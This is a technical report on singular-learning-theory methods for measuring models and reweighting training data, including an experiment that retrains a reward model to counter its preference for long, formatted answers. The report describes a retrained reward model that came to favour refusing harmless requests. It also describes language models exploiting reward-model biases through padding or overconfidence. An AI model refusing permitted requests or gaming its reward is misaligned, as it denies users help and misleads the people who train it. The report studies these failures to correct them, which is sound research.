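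They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li's networks. They then compared the averages for the three networks with the highest test scores with those for the three with the lowest. The strings at one extreme of this comparison were almost nested, with two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". The calculation predicted that these strings would make the nesting solution more complex and so favour counting.

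The other extreme was harder to interpret. The strings at the very end were correctly nested and had no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet chose the incorrect strings ranked just behind them. These had two more brackets of one kind than the other and tended to have too many closing brackets early on, as in ")))(". The calculation predicted that these strings would make the counting solution more complex and so favour nesting.

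Wang and Murfet then wrote programs to generate more strings of each type. The original dataset had 100,000 correct strings and 100,000 incorrect ones. For one new dataset, they replaced 36,600 of the incorrect strings with two copies of each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. For the other, they removed about two-thirds of the incorrect strings and added four copies of each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. Both rules classify all the added strings correctly, so the new data do not directly favor either rule.

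They trained 100 networks on each dataset, using 10 random starts and 10 orderings of the data:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the test strings | Measured change in the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | None |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 | Fell for both, but much more for nesting |

As predicted, all 100 networks trained with the almost-nested strings learned to count, although one might have expected these near misses to teach them to check nesting more carefully. This is the best evidence that susceptibilities can identify useful changes to the data that a person would not guess.

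The almost-equal strings also moved the networks in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet had chosen them to make counting more complex, but the strings made both solutions simpler, nesting much more than counting. Either change favours nesting in the free energy formula, which may be why the intervention still worked. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. The same kind of error could push training the wrong way in a model where the outcome is harder to measure.

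If the developers intended the model to learn nesting, the method was much better at eliminating that solution than at producing it. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to how common each kind of string was. In 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 are almost equal, so extra almost-nested strings change the data more. A control dataset that duplicated random incorrect strings the same number of times would help show how much of each shift came from choosing the right strings.

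Neither experiment tested the whole patterning equation. The first targeted a single known component. In the second, people looked at the extreme strings and wrote programs to imitate them. The later reward-model study was the first to use the pseudo-inverse to set a separate weight for every training example.

### The cost of measuring the data

Wang and Murfet measure compute in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on one sample of text, and count a backward pass as three forward passes. Training the small language model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes. Measuring one checkpoint well enough to map its tokens took about 40 million, nearly three times as many. Computing the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many as the training run.

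Most of this computation comes from repetition. Each of the 16 heads needed its own four chains of 300 draws, which makes 19,200 versions of the network. The total of 7.7 billion therefore works out to about 400,000 pieces of text per version. Whole-model observables, like those in the bracket experiment, take less compute because all the observables measured at one solution use the same samples.

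Wang and Murfet argue that the method takes less compute relative to training as models grow. When developers divide their compute well between model size and data, training compute grows with the square of model size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of heads and examples grows only in proportion to model size. A model ten times as large would then take a hundred times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to measure, so the ratio of measurement compute to training compute would fall from 500 to 50. At about 1.5 billion weights, the two would be equal.

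This argument is convincing for studying a model, because a fixed sample of text may be enough. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to measure all 384 attention heads of a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model at one checkpoint. The argument is less convincing for patterning, which needs a weight for each training example. Larger models train on more data, so if developers have to measure a constant share of it, the compute needed for measurement also grows with the square of model size. The ratio then stays at 500, or rises if the number of heads grows too.

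Wang and Murfet propose several ways round this. Developers could train a second model to predict susceptibilities, so that they would need to measure only a sample of the data. They could leave out many of the attention heads, since doing so gave similar results in the small model. They could change the data only during short periods when a structure is forming. Another option is to use the method where the dataset is small. The reward model had only 74,508 training examples, but measuring them still took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 data-centre processors.

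Both 2026 experiments used very small networks and fixed the data before training began. Wang and Murfet ultimately want to measure a model while it trains and adjust the data as its structure develops. Frequent small corrections would suit a linear approximation better than one large change, since each new measurement could correct the errors of the last. But the measurements would have to keep up with training, and in the small language model, mapping a single checkpoint took more compute than the whole training run.

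## What happened when the method was used to retrain a 9-billion-parameter reward model?

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues at Resolution applied patterning to a practical problem for the first time. They used it to reduce reward models' tendency to favour long and heavily formatted answers. After retraining, their model chose the correct answer much more often when the wrong one was longer or better formatted, but its accuracy fell by about as much when the correct answer was longer or better formatted.

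### Why reward models favour long answers

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. It scores each answer, and the difference between the two scores determines the predicted chance that each was the preferred one. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, and a lead of 2 means an 88% chance for the higher-scoring one. Training raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Developers then use the scores to train a language model to write answers that score well.

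*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* explains that people usually prefer more detailed answers, which contain more words. In open preference datasets, the longer answer is preferred 56% to 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that reward models amplify this mild tendency into a strong preference for length. A language model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

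For example, one reward model in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct sentence's score.

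Their benchmark, also called RM-Bench, tests for this with 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
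- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

The reward model that Wang and colleagues wanted to fix scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, which is below the 50% that guessing would score. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

### From a benchmark to a weight for every training pair

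The team turned this diagnosis into new training data in six steps.

1. They trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct, an open language model from Google, as a reward model, using one pass through a public dataset called Skywork-Reward-Preference. They excluded 2,504 of its 77,012 pairs from the later steps because their software had cut off the text before the answers began, which made the two answers identical. This left 74,508 pairs.

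2. They used SGLD to draw 400 slightly different versions of the trained model. For each version, they recorded the loss on every training pair and on the three RM-Bench splits. The covariances gave each training pair three susceptibilities, one for each split.

3. They chose a target of (2, −1, −2) for the changes in the Easy, Normal and Hard losses. It may seem odd to raise the Easy loss on purpose. But style is a helpful clue on Easy and a misleading one on Hard, so a model that stops using it should get worse on one and better on the other.

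4. They applied the pseudo-inverse from the previous section to get a number for each pair, multiplied it by a strength of 250, and added 1. The resulting weights averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56.

5. About 5% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight without its minus sign.

6. They trained Gemma 2 9B again on the reweighted pairs, repeating the run with five random seeds.

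Swapping the answers only roughly approximates a negative weight. If the model scores the originally preferred answer 2 points higher, the swapped pair pushes it toward the other answer about seven times as hard as the equation prescribes. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic and are still looking for a more principled treatment.

The team also applied the equation to changes far larger than the small ones it describes. At a strength of 250, it prescribes changes in the benchmark losses about as large as the losses themselves. The theory therefore supplied only the direction of the change, and the team found a useful target and strength by trying several.

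### A large gain on Hard, paid for on Easy

The table gives average accuracy over five seeds, including results for a gentler target from the same search and a more detailed target with fifteen observables. The overall score is the average over the four subject areas of RM-Bench. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark for which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected new prompts from people. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 cases have one good answer and three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026).

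| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Main target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Gentler target | 80.8 | 69.8 | 51.5 | 67.4 | 77.2 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the main target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, with a standard error of 1.2, and fell by 14.0 on Easy. The gap between the two splits shrank from 45 points to 17. The overall score fell by 0.4 and the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4.

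The reward model did rely less on style, but it didn't get better at judging content. Its accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, fell by 1.5 points. The trade could still be worthwhile, because training pushes a language model toward answers that score highly. If the reward model prefers padding, the language model will learn to exploit that, even if the preference does little harm to the reward model's average accuracy.

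The gentler target, which used a strength of 100, may offer the better trade-off because it raised the score on Hard by 9.2 points and barely changed the score on RewardBench 2.

The improvement also varied by type of prompt. On chat prompts, Hard accuracy more than doubled, from 29.9% to 65.9%, almost equal to Easy accuracy. On maths it rose from 21.4% to 35.2%, still worse than guessing, and on code it stayed at about 29%. Chat accounts for only 129 of the 1,327 prompts, but it makes up a quarter of the overall score and contributed nearly two-thirds of the 14.2-point gain.

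### Tracing a failure to 2,112 training pairs

The worst side effect appeared on a safety subset of 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to each prompt is to help, and the incorrect one is to refuse. Easy accuracy on this subset fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Some loss on Easy was intended, but Normal accuracy also fell, from 92.2% to 75.4%. The retrained model had come to score refusals too highly.

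Helpful answers are usually much longer than refusals, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the new weights had penalised helpfulness along with length. Since every weight belongs to a particular training pair, they could check. They searched the training data for phrases such as "I cannot help" and compared the average weights:

| Training pairs | Number | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 74,508 | 0.97 |
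| Only the preferred answer is a refusal | 2,384 | 0.96 |
| Only the rejected answer is a refusal | 3,466 | 0.51 |
| The same, with a preferred answer over twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 |

More than a quarter of the 2,112 pairs in the last row had negative weights. For those pairs, the swap had trained the model to prefer a refusal to a helpful answer. Nearly all of the 2,112 pairs came from the harmless requests in WildGuard, a safety dataset that also contains harmful ones.

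Length accounted for about 60% of the reduction in weight, and the rest was specific to refusals. Pairs with a similar difference in length but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56.

To test this explanation, the team set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1, left the other weights unchanged, and retrained with five seeds. The drop on the safety subset shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3 on Easy, and from 16.8 to 4.5 on Normal. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, slightly larger than before, and the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed the same.

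Changing fewer than 3% of the weights removed about two-thirds of the damage on Easy. This is one of the study's most useful results, and good evidence that those pairs caused the damage. But the diagnosis began with a benchmark that happened to test for needless refusals. The developers of another model might have no test that reveals such a side effect, and they would not know from the weights alone where to look.

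### A more detailed target

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by specifying the change more precisely. They divided RM-Bench into five categories, splitting the safety prompts by whether the model should help or refuse. They measured the Easy, Normal and Hard losses separately in each category, which gave fifteen observables. The new target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss in every category while holding the Normal loss fixed.

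Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts now fell by only 1.7 points, without any manual correction. Hard accuracy in maths rose by 22.7 points and the overall score by 1.7. The weights had almost no correlation with the difference in length between the two answers, so they reflected something subtler than a preference for short answers.

However, the new weights changed the data much more. The team had to swap the answers in 18% of the pairs, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, three times the drop with the main target. When a model improves on the benchmark used to choose its training data but gets worse on an independent one, it may just be fitting the first benchmark more closely.

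The average weights for groups of pairs give mixed evidence about whether the method identifies good data. The method increased the average weight of pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter style bias. But it reduced the weight of pairs from Magpie Ultra, which make up nearly a third of the data and look reasonable to a human reader. Those pairs helped on RM-Bench in general, but they helped more on Easy than on Hard, which counted against them. Reducing their weight might explain part of the loss on RewardBench 2, though nobody has tested this.

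### Would a simpler method have worked?

As an alternative that requires no susceptibilities, Wang and colleagues reweighted the pairs by length alone in a single run. Easy accuracy fell by 41 points, Hard accuracy rose by 30, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4. The model now preferred short answers so strongly that it did better on Hard than on Easy.

This control shows that a crude length penalty can do great damage, but the penalty was much harsher than patterning. Its weights ranged from about −1.5 to 3.4, depending on the difference in length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker version might do better. A fairer test would adjust the penalty's strength until its gain on Hard matched patterning's, then compare the side effects.

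The main published competitor is SteerRM, from Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), which changes a reward model without retraining it. They wrote 500 pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had Markdown formatting. They used sparse autoencoders to find the ten features of the model's internal activity that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets those features to zero.

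In six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, this raised Hard accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points. When Sun and colleagues took the formatted pairs from RM-Bench itself, one model gained 13.2 points on Hard and 2.0 overall but lost 6.9 on Easy. Wang and colleagues consider this the fairest comparison, since they also used RM-Bench to design their change. Patterning gained a similar amount on Hard but lost twice as much on Easy and gained nothing overall.

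Sun and colleagues report larger gains for SteerRM than the 13.2 points that Wang and colleagues call its strongest reported gain. When Sun's team took the features found in one reward model and suppressed them in others, one model gained 14.2 points on Hard and 0.6 overall. Another gained 28.4 on Hard but lost 6.5 overall. Neither team tested both methods on the same model, so we can't tell from these figures which is better. SteerRM certainly takes fewer resources if someone has already trained suitable sparse autoencoders, but patterning doesn't require developers to first isolate the bias in matched pairs of answers.

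Better data can achieve far more than either method. Wang and colleagues reproduce results for the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. An 8-billion-parameter model in the series scored 86.5% on Hard and 97.0% on Easy. Its training used about 350 times as many pairs as the patterning experiment, so reweighting may still suit developers who can't afford to collect more data. Some biases also remain with this approach. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model from the same series often favours answers with redundant spacing or invented facts.

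### Reusing the weights on other models

Measuring the susceptibilities took more compute than any other part of the experiment, because the team had to calculate the loss of 400 versions of the model on every training pair. If training on a pair takes four times as much compute as evaluating it, as Wang and Murfet assumed for their small model, the measurement took about 100 times as much compute as training the reward model once. The same susceptibilities can be reused for every new target, but each target requires another training run.

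The cost would matter less if developers could reuse the weights. Wang and colleagues therefore used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other models, without measuring any new susceptibilities. The table shows the changes in accuracy with the main target, in percentage points:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (measured) | −14.0 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
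| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

The weights worked almost as well on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as on the 9-billion-parameter one they came from. Measuring the larger model directly would have taken about three times as much compute, so reusing the weights saved thousands of processor hours. On Llama, the gain of 2.8 points had a standard error of 1.6, so it could be mostly due to chance.

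The fifteen-observable weights transferred less well. On Llama, a different family of models, they raised Hard by only 1.9 points, a small part of the original gain, and lowered RewardBench 2 by 4.8, slightly more than on the original model.

Reusing patterning weights on a larger model resembles muP's transfer of settings from small models to large ones. But the patterning weights were moved to a model three times as large, while in the GPT-3 test of muP, the full model was about 170 times as large as the proxy. The muP search also took far less compute than the full training run. To save as much compute with patterning, developers would need to measure a much smaller model than the one they want to train. Wang and colleagues did not test whether weights from the 2-billion-parameter model would work on the 27-billion-parameter one.

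muP also has a mathematical theory behind its conversion of learning rates, whereas Wang and colleagues copied the weights unchanged and found that they worked, with no theory to predict how far this would go. The weights also belong to one dataset, so a developer with new preference pairs would have to measure those, whereas a learning-rate rule doesn't depend on a list of examples.

### How strong is the evidence?

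The main gain is unlikely to be the result of a lucky training run, because the retraining was repeated with five seeds. The five runs are weaker evidence that the measurement is reliable, because they all used the same set of weights. The sampler also has the theoretical problems described earlier, although the retraining tested its results directly.

A more serious weakness is that Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to score the result. The models never trained on its answers, and with the main target each weight depended on only three measurements, so the weights could capture little about individual prompts. But they could still suit the particular ways RM-Bench varies style. Wang and colleagues could have calculated the weights from half the prompts and tested the model on the other half, but they report no such test.

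RewardBench 2 is a partial check, since its prompts weren't used to calculate the weights. But the team looked at its scores when choosing the target and strength, so they call it a validation benchmark rather than an untouched final test. The true drop in performance could be somewhat larger than the 1.4 points they report.

Neither benchmark shows what happens when a developer trains a language model with the new reward model. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the performance of language models trained using four reward models, and found a moderate correlation of 0.55. With so few models, the correlation was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

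There is also reason to expect trouble at this stage. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can push a language model to exploit another. When they penalised a 3-billion-parameter model for long answers while training it with a reward model, its answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

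They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can rule this out. Their proof constructs four cases that differ only in the language model the developer then trains. The test answers, the true quality of each answer and the reward models' scores are identical in all four. In one case the correction works cleanly, and in another it helps overall but strengthens a second bias. In the other two it makes the trained model worse, either by shifting it to a different bias or by removing useful information from the reward.

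RM-Bench and the main RewardBench 2 score both use fixed answers, so the patterning results can't distinguish between these cases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend letting the reward model choose the best of several newly written answers, or using it in a short training run, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None of the 30 earlier studies they surveyed provided all the evidence needed either. As a next step, Wang and colleagues suggest targeting the trained language model's behaviour directly.

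### Safety, product quality or both?

Most of the immediate benefit would be to product quality. Users dislike padded answers, so a company has commercial reasons to stop its reward model from encouraging them. The experiment is also an early example of how a safety method could improve a product, although it did not make training cheaper or the reward model more accurate overall. The first version might have made the product worse, since a language model trained with it could learn to refuse harmless requests.

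The gain also matters for safety, because a reward model that prefers polished wrong answers to plain correct ones teaches a language model to put style ahead of accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose style bias partly to test how well developers can control a model's behaviour. If developers can't control something as simple as a preference for length, they have little reason to expect that they can control more consequential behaviour.

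Passing this test is weaker evidence about the harder problems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that simple corrections worked for biases in length, uncertainty and the position of an answer, but not for sycophancy. RM-Bench can vary an answer's style while keeping its content the same, but it is much harder to write two answers that differ only in sycophancy, because agreeing with a user is sometimes correct.

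## Which jobs in a training run could these tools do better than existing ones?

Patterning can change what a reward model prefers, but developers already have ways to choose data, monitor a run, set the learning rate and shrink the finished model. They have little reason to switch unless SLT's methods do one of these jobs better. The best direct test so far compared methods for predicting the effects of training data. The SLT method tied with the leading existing one on a small image classifier and scored lower on a small language model.

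| Job | Existing tools | What SLT offers | Evidence from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Quality filters, influence functions, selection during training | Patterning, Bayesian influence functions | A tie on images, a lower score on text |
| Spotting trouble, choosing a checkpoint | Loss, benchmarks, gradient size | LLC, susceptibilities | Suggestive cases only |
| Setting the learning rate and batch size | Small trial runs, muP | A measurement that responds to these settings | No rule to compare |
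| Compressing a model | Compress it and test it | A possible theoretical limit | The LLC tracks compressibility, but so does the training step |
| Timing changes to the data | Selection during training | Patterning during training | Still a proposal |

### Choosing training data

Developers of language models do most of their data selection before training begins. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) lists the usual methods. Some developers use classifiers that score each document's quality, and others use small trial models to set the proportions of different kinds of text. A classifier needs to read each document only once. Patterning is at a large disadvantage for selecting pretraining data, since measuring susceptibilities took far more compute than training even a small language model.

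A newer approach selects data during training. At each step, Fan and colleagues draw twice as many examples as they need and estimate how each would change the weights. They favour examples that would lower the loss on a small validation set, and penalise examples that duplicate each other's effects. If the scores follow a bell curve, keeping the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. For example, if a random batch lowers the validation loss by 0.010 and the standard deviation is 0.005, the selected batch should lower it by 0.014.

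The benefit depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Lion keeps only the sign of each change, which can make the candidates look almost identical and leave little basis for choosing among them. AdamW, a common version of Adam, gives more informative scores. In tests on models with 124 million and 720 million weights, AdamW's scores worked best even when the models were trained with Muon, a different optimizer. Patterning's equation doesn't include the optimizer, because it describes how a Bayesian posterior responds to data.

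Influence functions are the closest existing alternative to patterning. They estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for more. Suppose a model has a single weight, the total training loss has a curvature of 50 at the trained value, and one example's loss has a slope of 2 there. Counting that example twice moves the weight by about −2/50, or −0.04. If the test loss has a slope of 3 at the trained value, the test loss changes by about 3 × −0.04, or −0.12.

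In a degenerate landscape, some directions have no curvature, so this calculation divides by zero. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to every curvature. With a constant of 1, the answer above hardly changes. But in a flat direction, the same example would move the weight by −2, a figure that depends entirely on the constant. Large models also have far too many curvatures to calculate exactly. EK-FAC, a leading approximation, simplifies the problem by treating each layer separately.

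*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses SGLD to estimate the covariance between the loss on a training example and the loss on a test example, which avoids calculating curvature. Wang and colleagues point out that this covariance is nearly the same as a susceptibility. Tests of Bayesian influence functions are therefore also indirect tests of the measurements behind patterning.

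Kreer and colleagues show that in a bowl-shaped loss landscape, the main term of the Bayesian influence function equals the damped influence function. Any gain in accuracy from the Bayesian version must therefore come from avoiding EK-FAC's approximations or from parts of the landscape that are not bowl-shaped. In Pythia-1B, the landscape close to the trained weights was very nearly bowl-shaped.

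Kreer and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy on an image classifier with about 2 million weights. They predicted how each training image would affect the loss on each test image, then retrained the network on 100 random subsets of the data and checked how well the predictions ranked the actual losses. The Bayesian method did slightly better than EK-FAC with small training sets and slightly worse with large ones, and both beat two simpler methods. But the scores varied a lot when they repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds. Kreer and colleagues say this could mean that the test is unreliable, or that influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

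The language result was less favourable. The team fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random subsets of a set of Wikipedia articles and calculated the same kind of correlation:

| Method | Mean correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Comparing gradients, ignoring curvature | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The spread is wide, so the ranking could change in another test. But the Bayesian score was the best from a wide search over sampler settings, and it was still only about half the score of a method that ignores curvature. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling from language models and expect better samplers to close it.

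EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifier, while the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models tested. The Pythia comparison used only 400 training sequences and 18 test prompts, and EK-FAC first had to fit its approximation to a million samples of text. Developers need to do that fitting only once and can reuse it for many later questions. The team compared only speed on the larger models because retraining them many times would have taken too much computation, so the Bayesian method's accuracy on those models is unknown.

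For patterning, the speed advantage might disappear, because patterning involves only a few queries about a very large number of training examples. In the reward-model experiment, Wang and colleagues evaluated 400 versions of the model on every training pair. An ordinary influence function needs one gradient per pair, which by Wang and Murfet's count takes about as much compute as four evaluations. Apart from the initial fit, it would therefore take about a hundredth of the compute. The same pseudo-inverse could then turn the influences into weights. Wang and colleagues' main results don't include this baseline, which would show whether the sampling is worth the extra compute.

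Other researchers already use influence functions to change training data. Wang and colleagues cite one team that made reward models more accurate by removing preference pairs based on their influence. Another team, which presented its method as an attack, started from a chosen behaviour, as patterning does, and edited a small fraction of the training documents to produce that behaviour in the retrained model.

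The Bayesian method has a clearer advantage in tracing the effects of individual tokens, because it calculates the influence of every token on every other token in one batch. EK-FAC would need a separate pass for each token, which Kreer and colleagues consider impractical. In Pythia-2.8B, the Bayesian method linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". The Bayesian method might help a developer find which phrase in a document caused a problem, even if it is no better at selecting whole documents.

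*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* compares susceptibilities with simpler statistics more directly. Hitchcock and others trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16-by-16 grids of squares in which the filled squares form an unbroken path from bottom to top. Some training grids were sparse and others dense. They measured susceptibilities at squares that had to be filled to complete a path, and concluded that sparse grids would help the model learn faster to make paths. The model learned faster when they retrained it with more of the sparse grids, and more slowly with more of the dense ones.

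They also looked at three simpler statistics. The loss did not consistently rise or fall with density, and the size of the gradient was too noisy to be useful. The third, gradient alignment, measured how well the gradient at each density lined up with the gradient at the essential squares. It ranked the densities consistently, as the susceptibilities did, but changed sign twice and separated them less cleanly. An engineer using it might still have chosen the sparse grids. The researchers compared the curves by eye and didn't retrain a model on the data each statistic would have selected.

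Susceptibilities also took a lot of compute to estimate here. Each estimate used 12 chains of 10,240 steps with 256 grids per step, or about 31 million grids, compared with about 17 million for the entire training run.

### Spotting trouble and choosing a checkpoint

Engineers can track the loss and the size of the gradient throughout a run, and test saved checkpoints on benchmarks. Many training programs already calculate the gradient's size at every step to limit unusually large updates. A new tool has to provide information that these measurements and tests don't.

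There may be room for a new measure for choosing checkpoints, since none of the ordinary ones is clearly best. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. They chose checkpoints by validation loss or by a measure such as accuracy, and compared each choice with the best checkpoint from the full run. The measure they ultimately cared about often did at least as well as the loss when they chose after training had finished, but it could do worse when it also determined when to stop training. No measure was best in every setting, though language models may behave differently from these classifiers.

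Researchers could test the LLC in the same way, but they would first need a rule for which value to prefer. The model with the lowest LLC is often one that has barely begun to learn. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Einar Urdshals, Edmund Lau and others found that the LLC rose smoothly during training in all but the three smallest Pythia models they measured, which gives an engineer no obvious moment to intervene.

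Compute is less of an obstacle for this job than for choosing data. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on one H200 data-centre processor. The sampling steps used about 26 million tokens, far fewer than a full training run uses. Timaeus, the research organisation where Murfet and Hoogland worked before Resolution, reports that a few hundred samples often give consistent measurements even in large models. But consistent estimates can all be wrong in the same way, and in Pythia-1B the standard sampler moved so far from the trained weights that it broke the model.

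The Pythia study contains one hint, noticed afterwards, that the LLC can reveal a training fault. The smallest model had a very large estimated LLC at step 90,000, where the researchers suspected that training had become unstable. To show that the LLC is worth monitoring, researchers would have to take runs with known faults and compare how early the LLC, the loss and the gradient reveal the faults, and how often each gives a false alarm. The comparison should also include ordinary curvature, since it ranked the components of Pythia-1B almost exactly as the LLC did.

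A susceptibility can be more specific. Hitchcock and others also trained a model with about 430,000 weights to predict the movement of 64 particles in a box. They measured how the loss would respond to data with stronger collisions when only the attention heads could vary. Early in training, such data would have raised this loss. Later it would have lowered it, and this change came just as the model's errors on colliding particles fell rapidly. When they let all the weights vary, the signal disappeared.

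The error on colliding particles detected the new ability just as well as the susceptibility did, and was much simpler to calculate. The susceptibility added evidence that the attention heads were involved, but the researchers had to choose both the heads and the collisions in advance. They note that adding more physical quantities takes little extra computation once the sampling is done, so an engineer could monitor many at once, though someone would still have to think of them.

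### Setting the learning rate, batch size and schedule

Lau and colleagues found that the learning rate and batch size affect the LLC of their image classifier. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* cites those experiments as a check that the estimator behaves as a measure of complexity should. Neither study derives a rule from the LLC for choosing a learning rate, batch size or schedule.

The problem with choosing training settings by their LLC is that an engineer can measure the LLC of a solution only after training has reached it, and by then can also measure the loss and accuracy directly. In Lau and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy alone would have identified the better settings. The LLC would be more useful if engineers could measure it early in training to predict which settings would do best at the end, or measure it in a small model to predict the best settings for a large one.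 muP already lets engineers use small models to choose learning rates for large ones.

Choosing a learning rate is currently a problem for the LLC estimator too. For the Pythia measurements, the researchers used a sampler step size of 0.001 for the smallest model and 0.000003 for the largest, a difference of more than 300-fold. muP might help transfer such settings between model sizes, so existing training tools may be more useful to SLT in this area than SLT is to them.

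### Compressing a trained model

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. One common method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely, using fewer bits. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Meta used quantization to roughly halve the memory its Llama models needed and double the amount of text they could process in a given time.

SLT offers an explanation of why this works. Rounding the weights does little harm if they stay within the region where the loss is nearly the same. A lower LLC means a larger region, so the allowed values can be further apart. The researchers estimate the number of bits needed for each weight as

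bits per weight ≈ (λ/*d*) × log₂(1/ε)

where λ is the LLC, *d* is the number of weights and ε is the acceptable rise in loss. If the data determine every weight, λ is *d*/2, and keeping the rise to 1/256 takes about 4 bits per weight. If λ is a tenth as large, the estimate falls to 0.4 bits.

This argument compares only volumes, but shape also matters. A canyon 1 unit long and 0.01 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 0.1. But the square is ten times as wide, so rounding the weights to a grid of such squares could put them far up the canyon wall. The researchers describe this part of their theory as less formal.

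A related theorem states that, for *n* examples, there is a code whose description of both a model and its data is about λ log *n* longer than the shortest possible description of the data. For a model without degeneracy, the extra length is (*d*/2) log *n*. The proof assumes that the model can match the true source of the data exactly, and it shows only that such a code exists, not how to compress a language model in practice.

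To test the connection, the researchers used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They reduced the number of values each weight could take until the loss rose by 0.5, and compared that number with the estimated LLC. Models with a higher LLC needed more values. Within each model, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation over selected ranges of checkpoints.

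A rise of 0.5 in loss cuts the probability given to the correct token by about 40% on average, which is probably more damage than a developer would accept. But other tolerances gave similar curves.

The relationship was weaker for other kinds of compression. When the researchers replaced large matrices of weights with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened late in training for the largest model. Removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare with the LLC.

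Even the close fit for quantization is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the LLC and the number of values needed rise as training continues. When the researchers plotted the number of values against the training step instead, they got similar curves. Within a single run, almost anything that rises steadily will correlate with compressibility. A better test would compare models of the same size, trained for the same number of steps, whose LLCs differ because of their learning rates or data. If the models with lower LLCs also tolerated more compression, the result would be much harder to explain by training time alone.

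The study therefore partly explains compression but does not offer a better way to do it. Developers can find out how far a model can be quantized by quantizing it and measuring the loss, as the researchers did. The LLC could add an estimate of the theoretical limit, which developers could use to judge whether a better method is worth looking for, but current estimates are not reliable enough for this.

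A limit would also matter for security. Timaeus planned this work with the UK government's AI Security Institute, partly to find out how small a stolen model could be made.

### Timing changes to the data

The most distinctive use of SLT would be to change the training data just as a structure is forming in the model. This is still a proposal, because both patterning studies fixed the data before training began.

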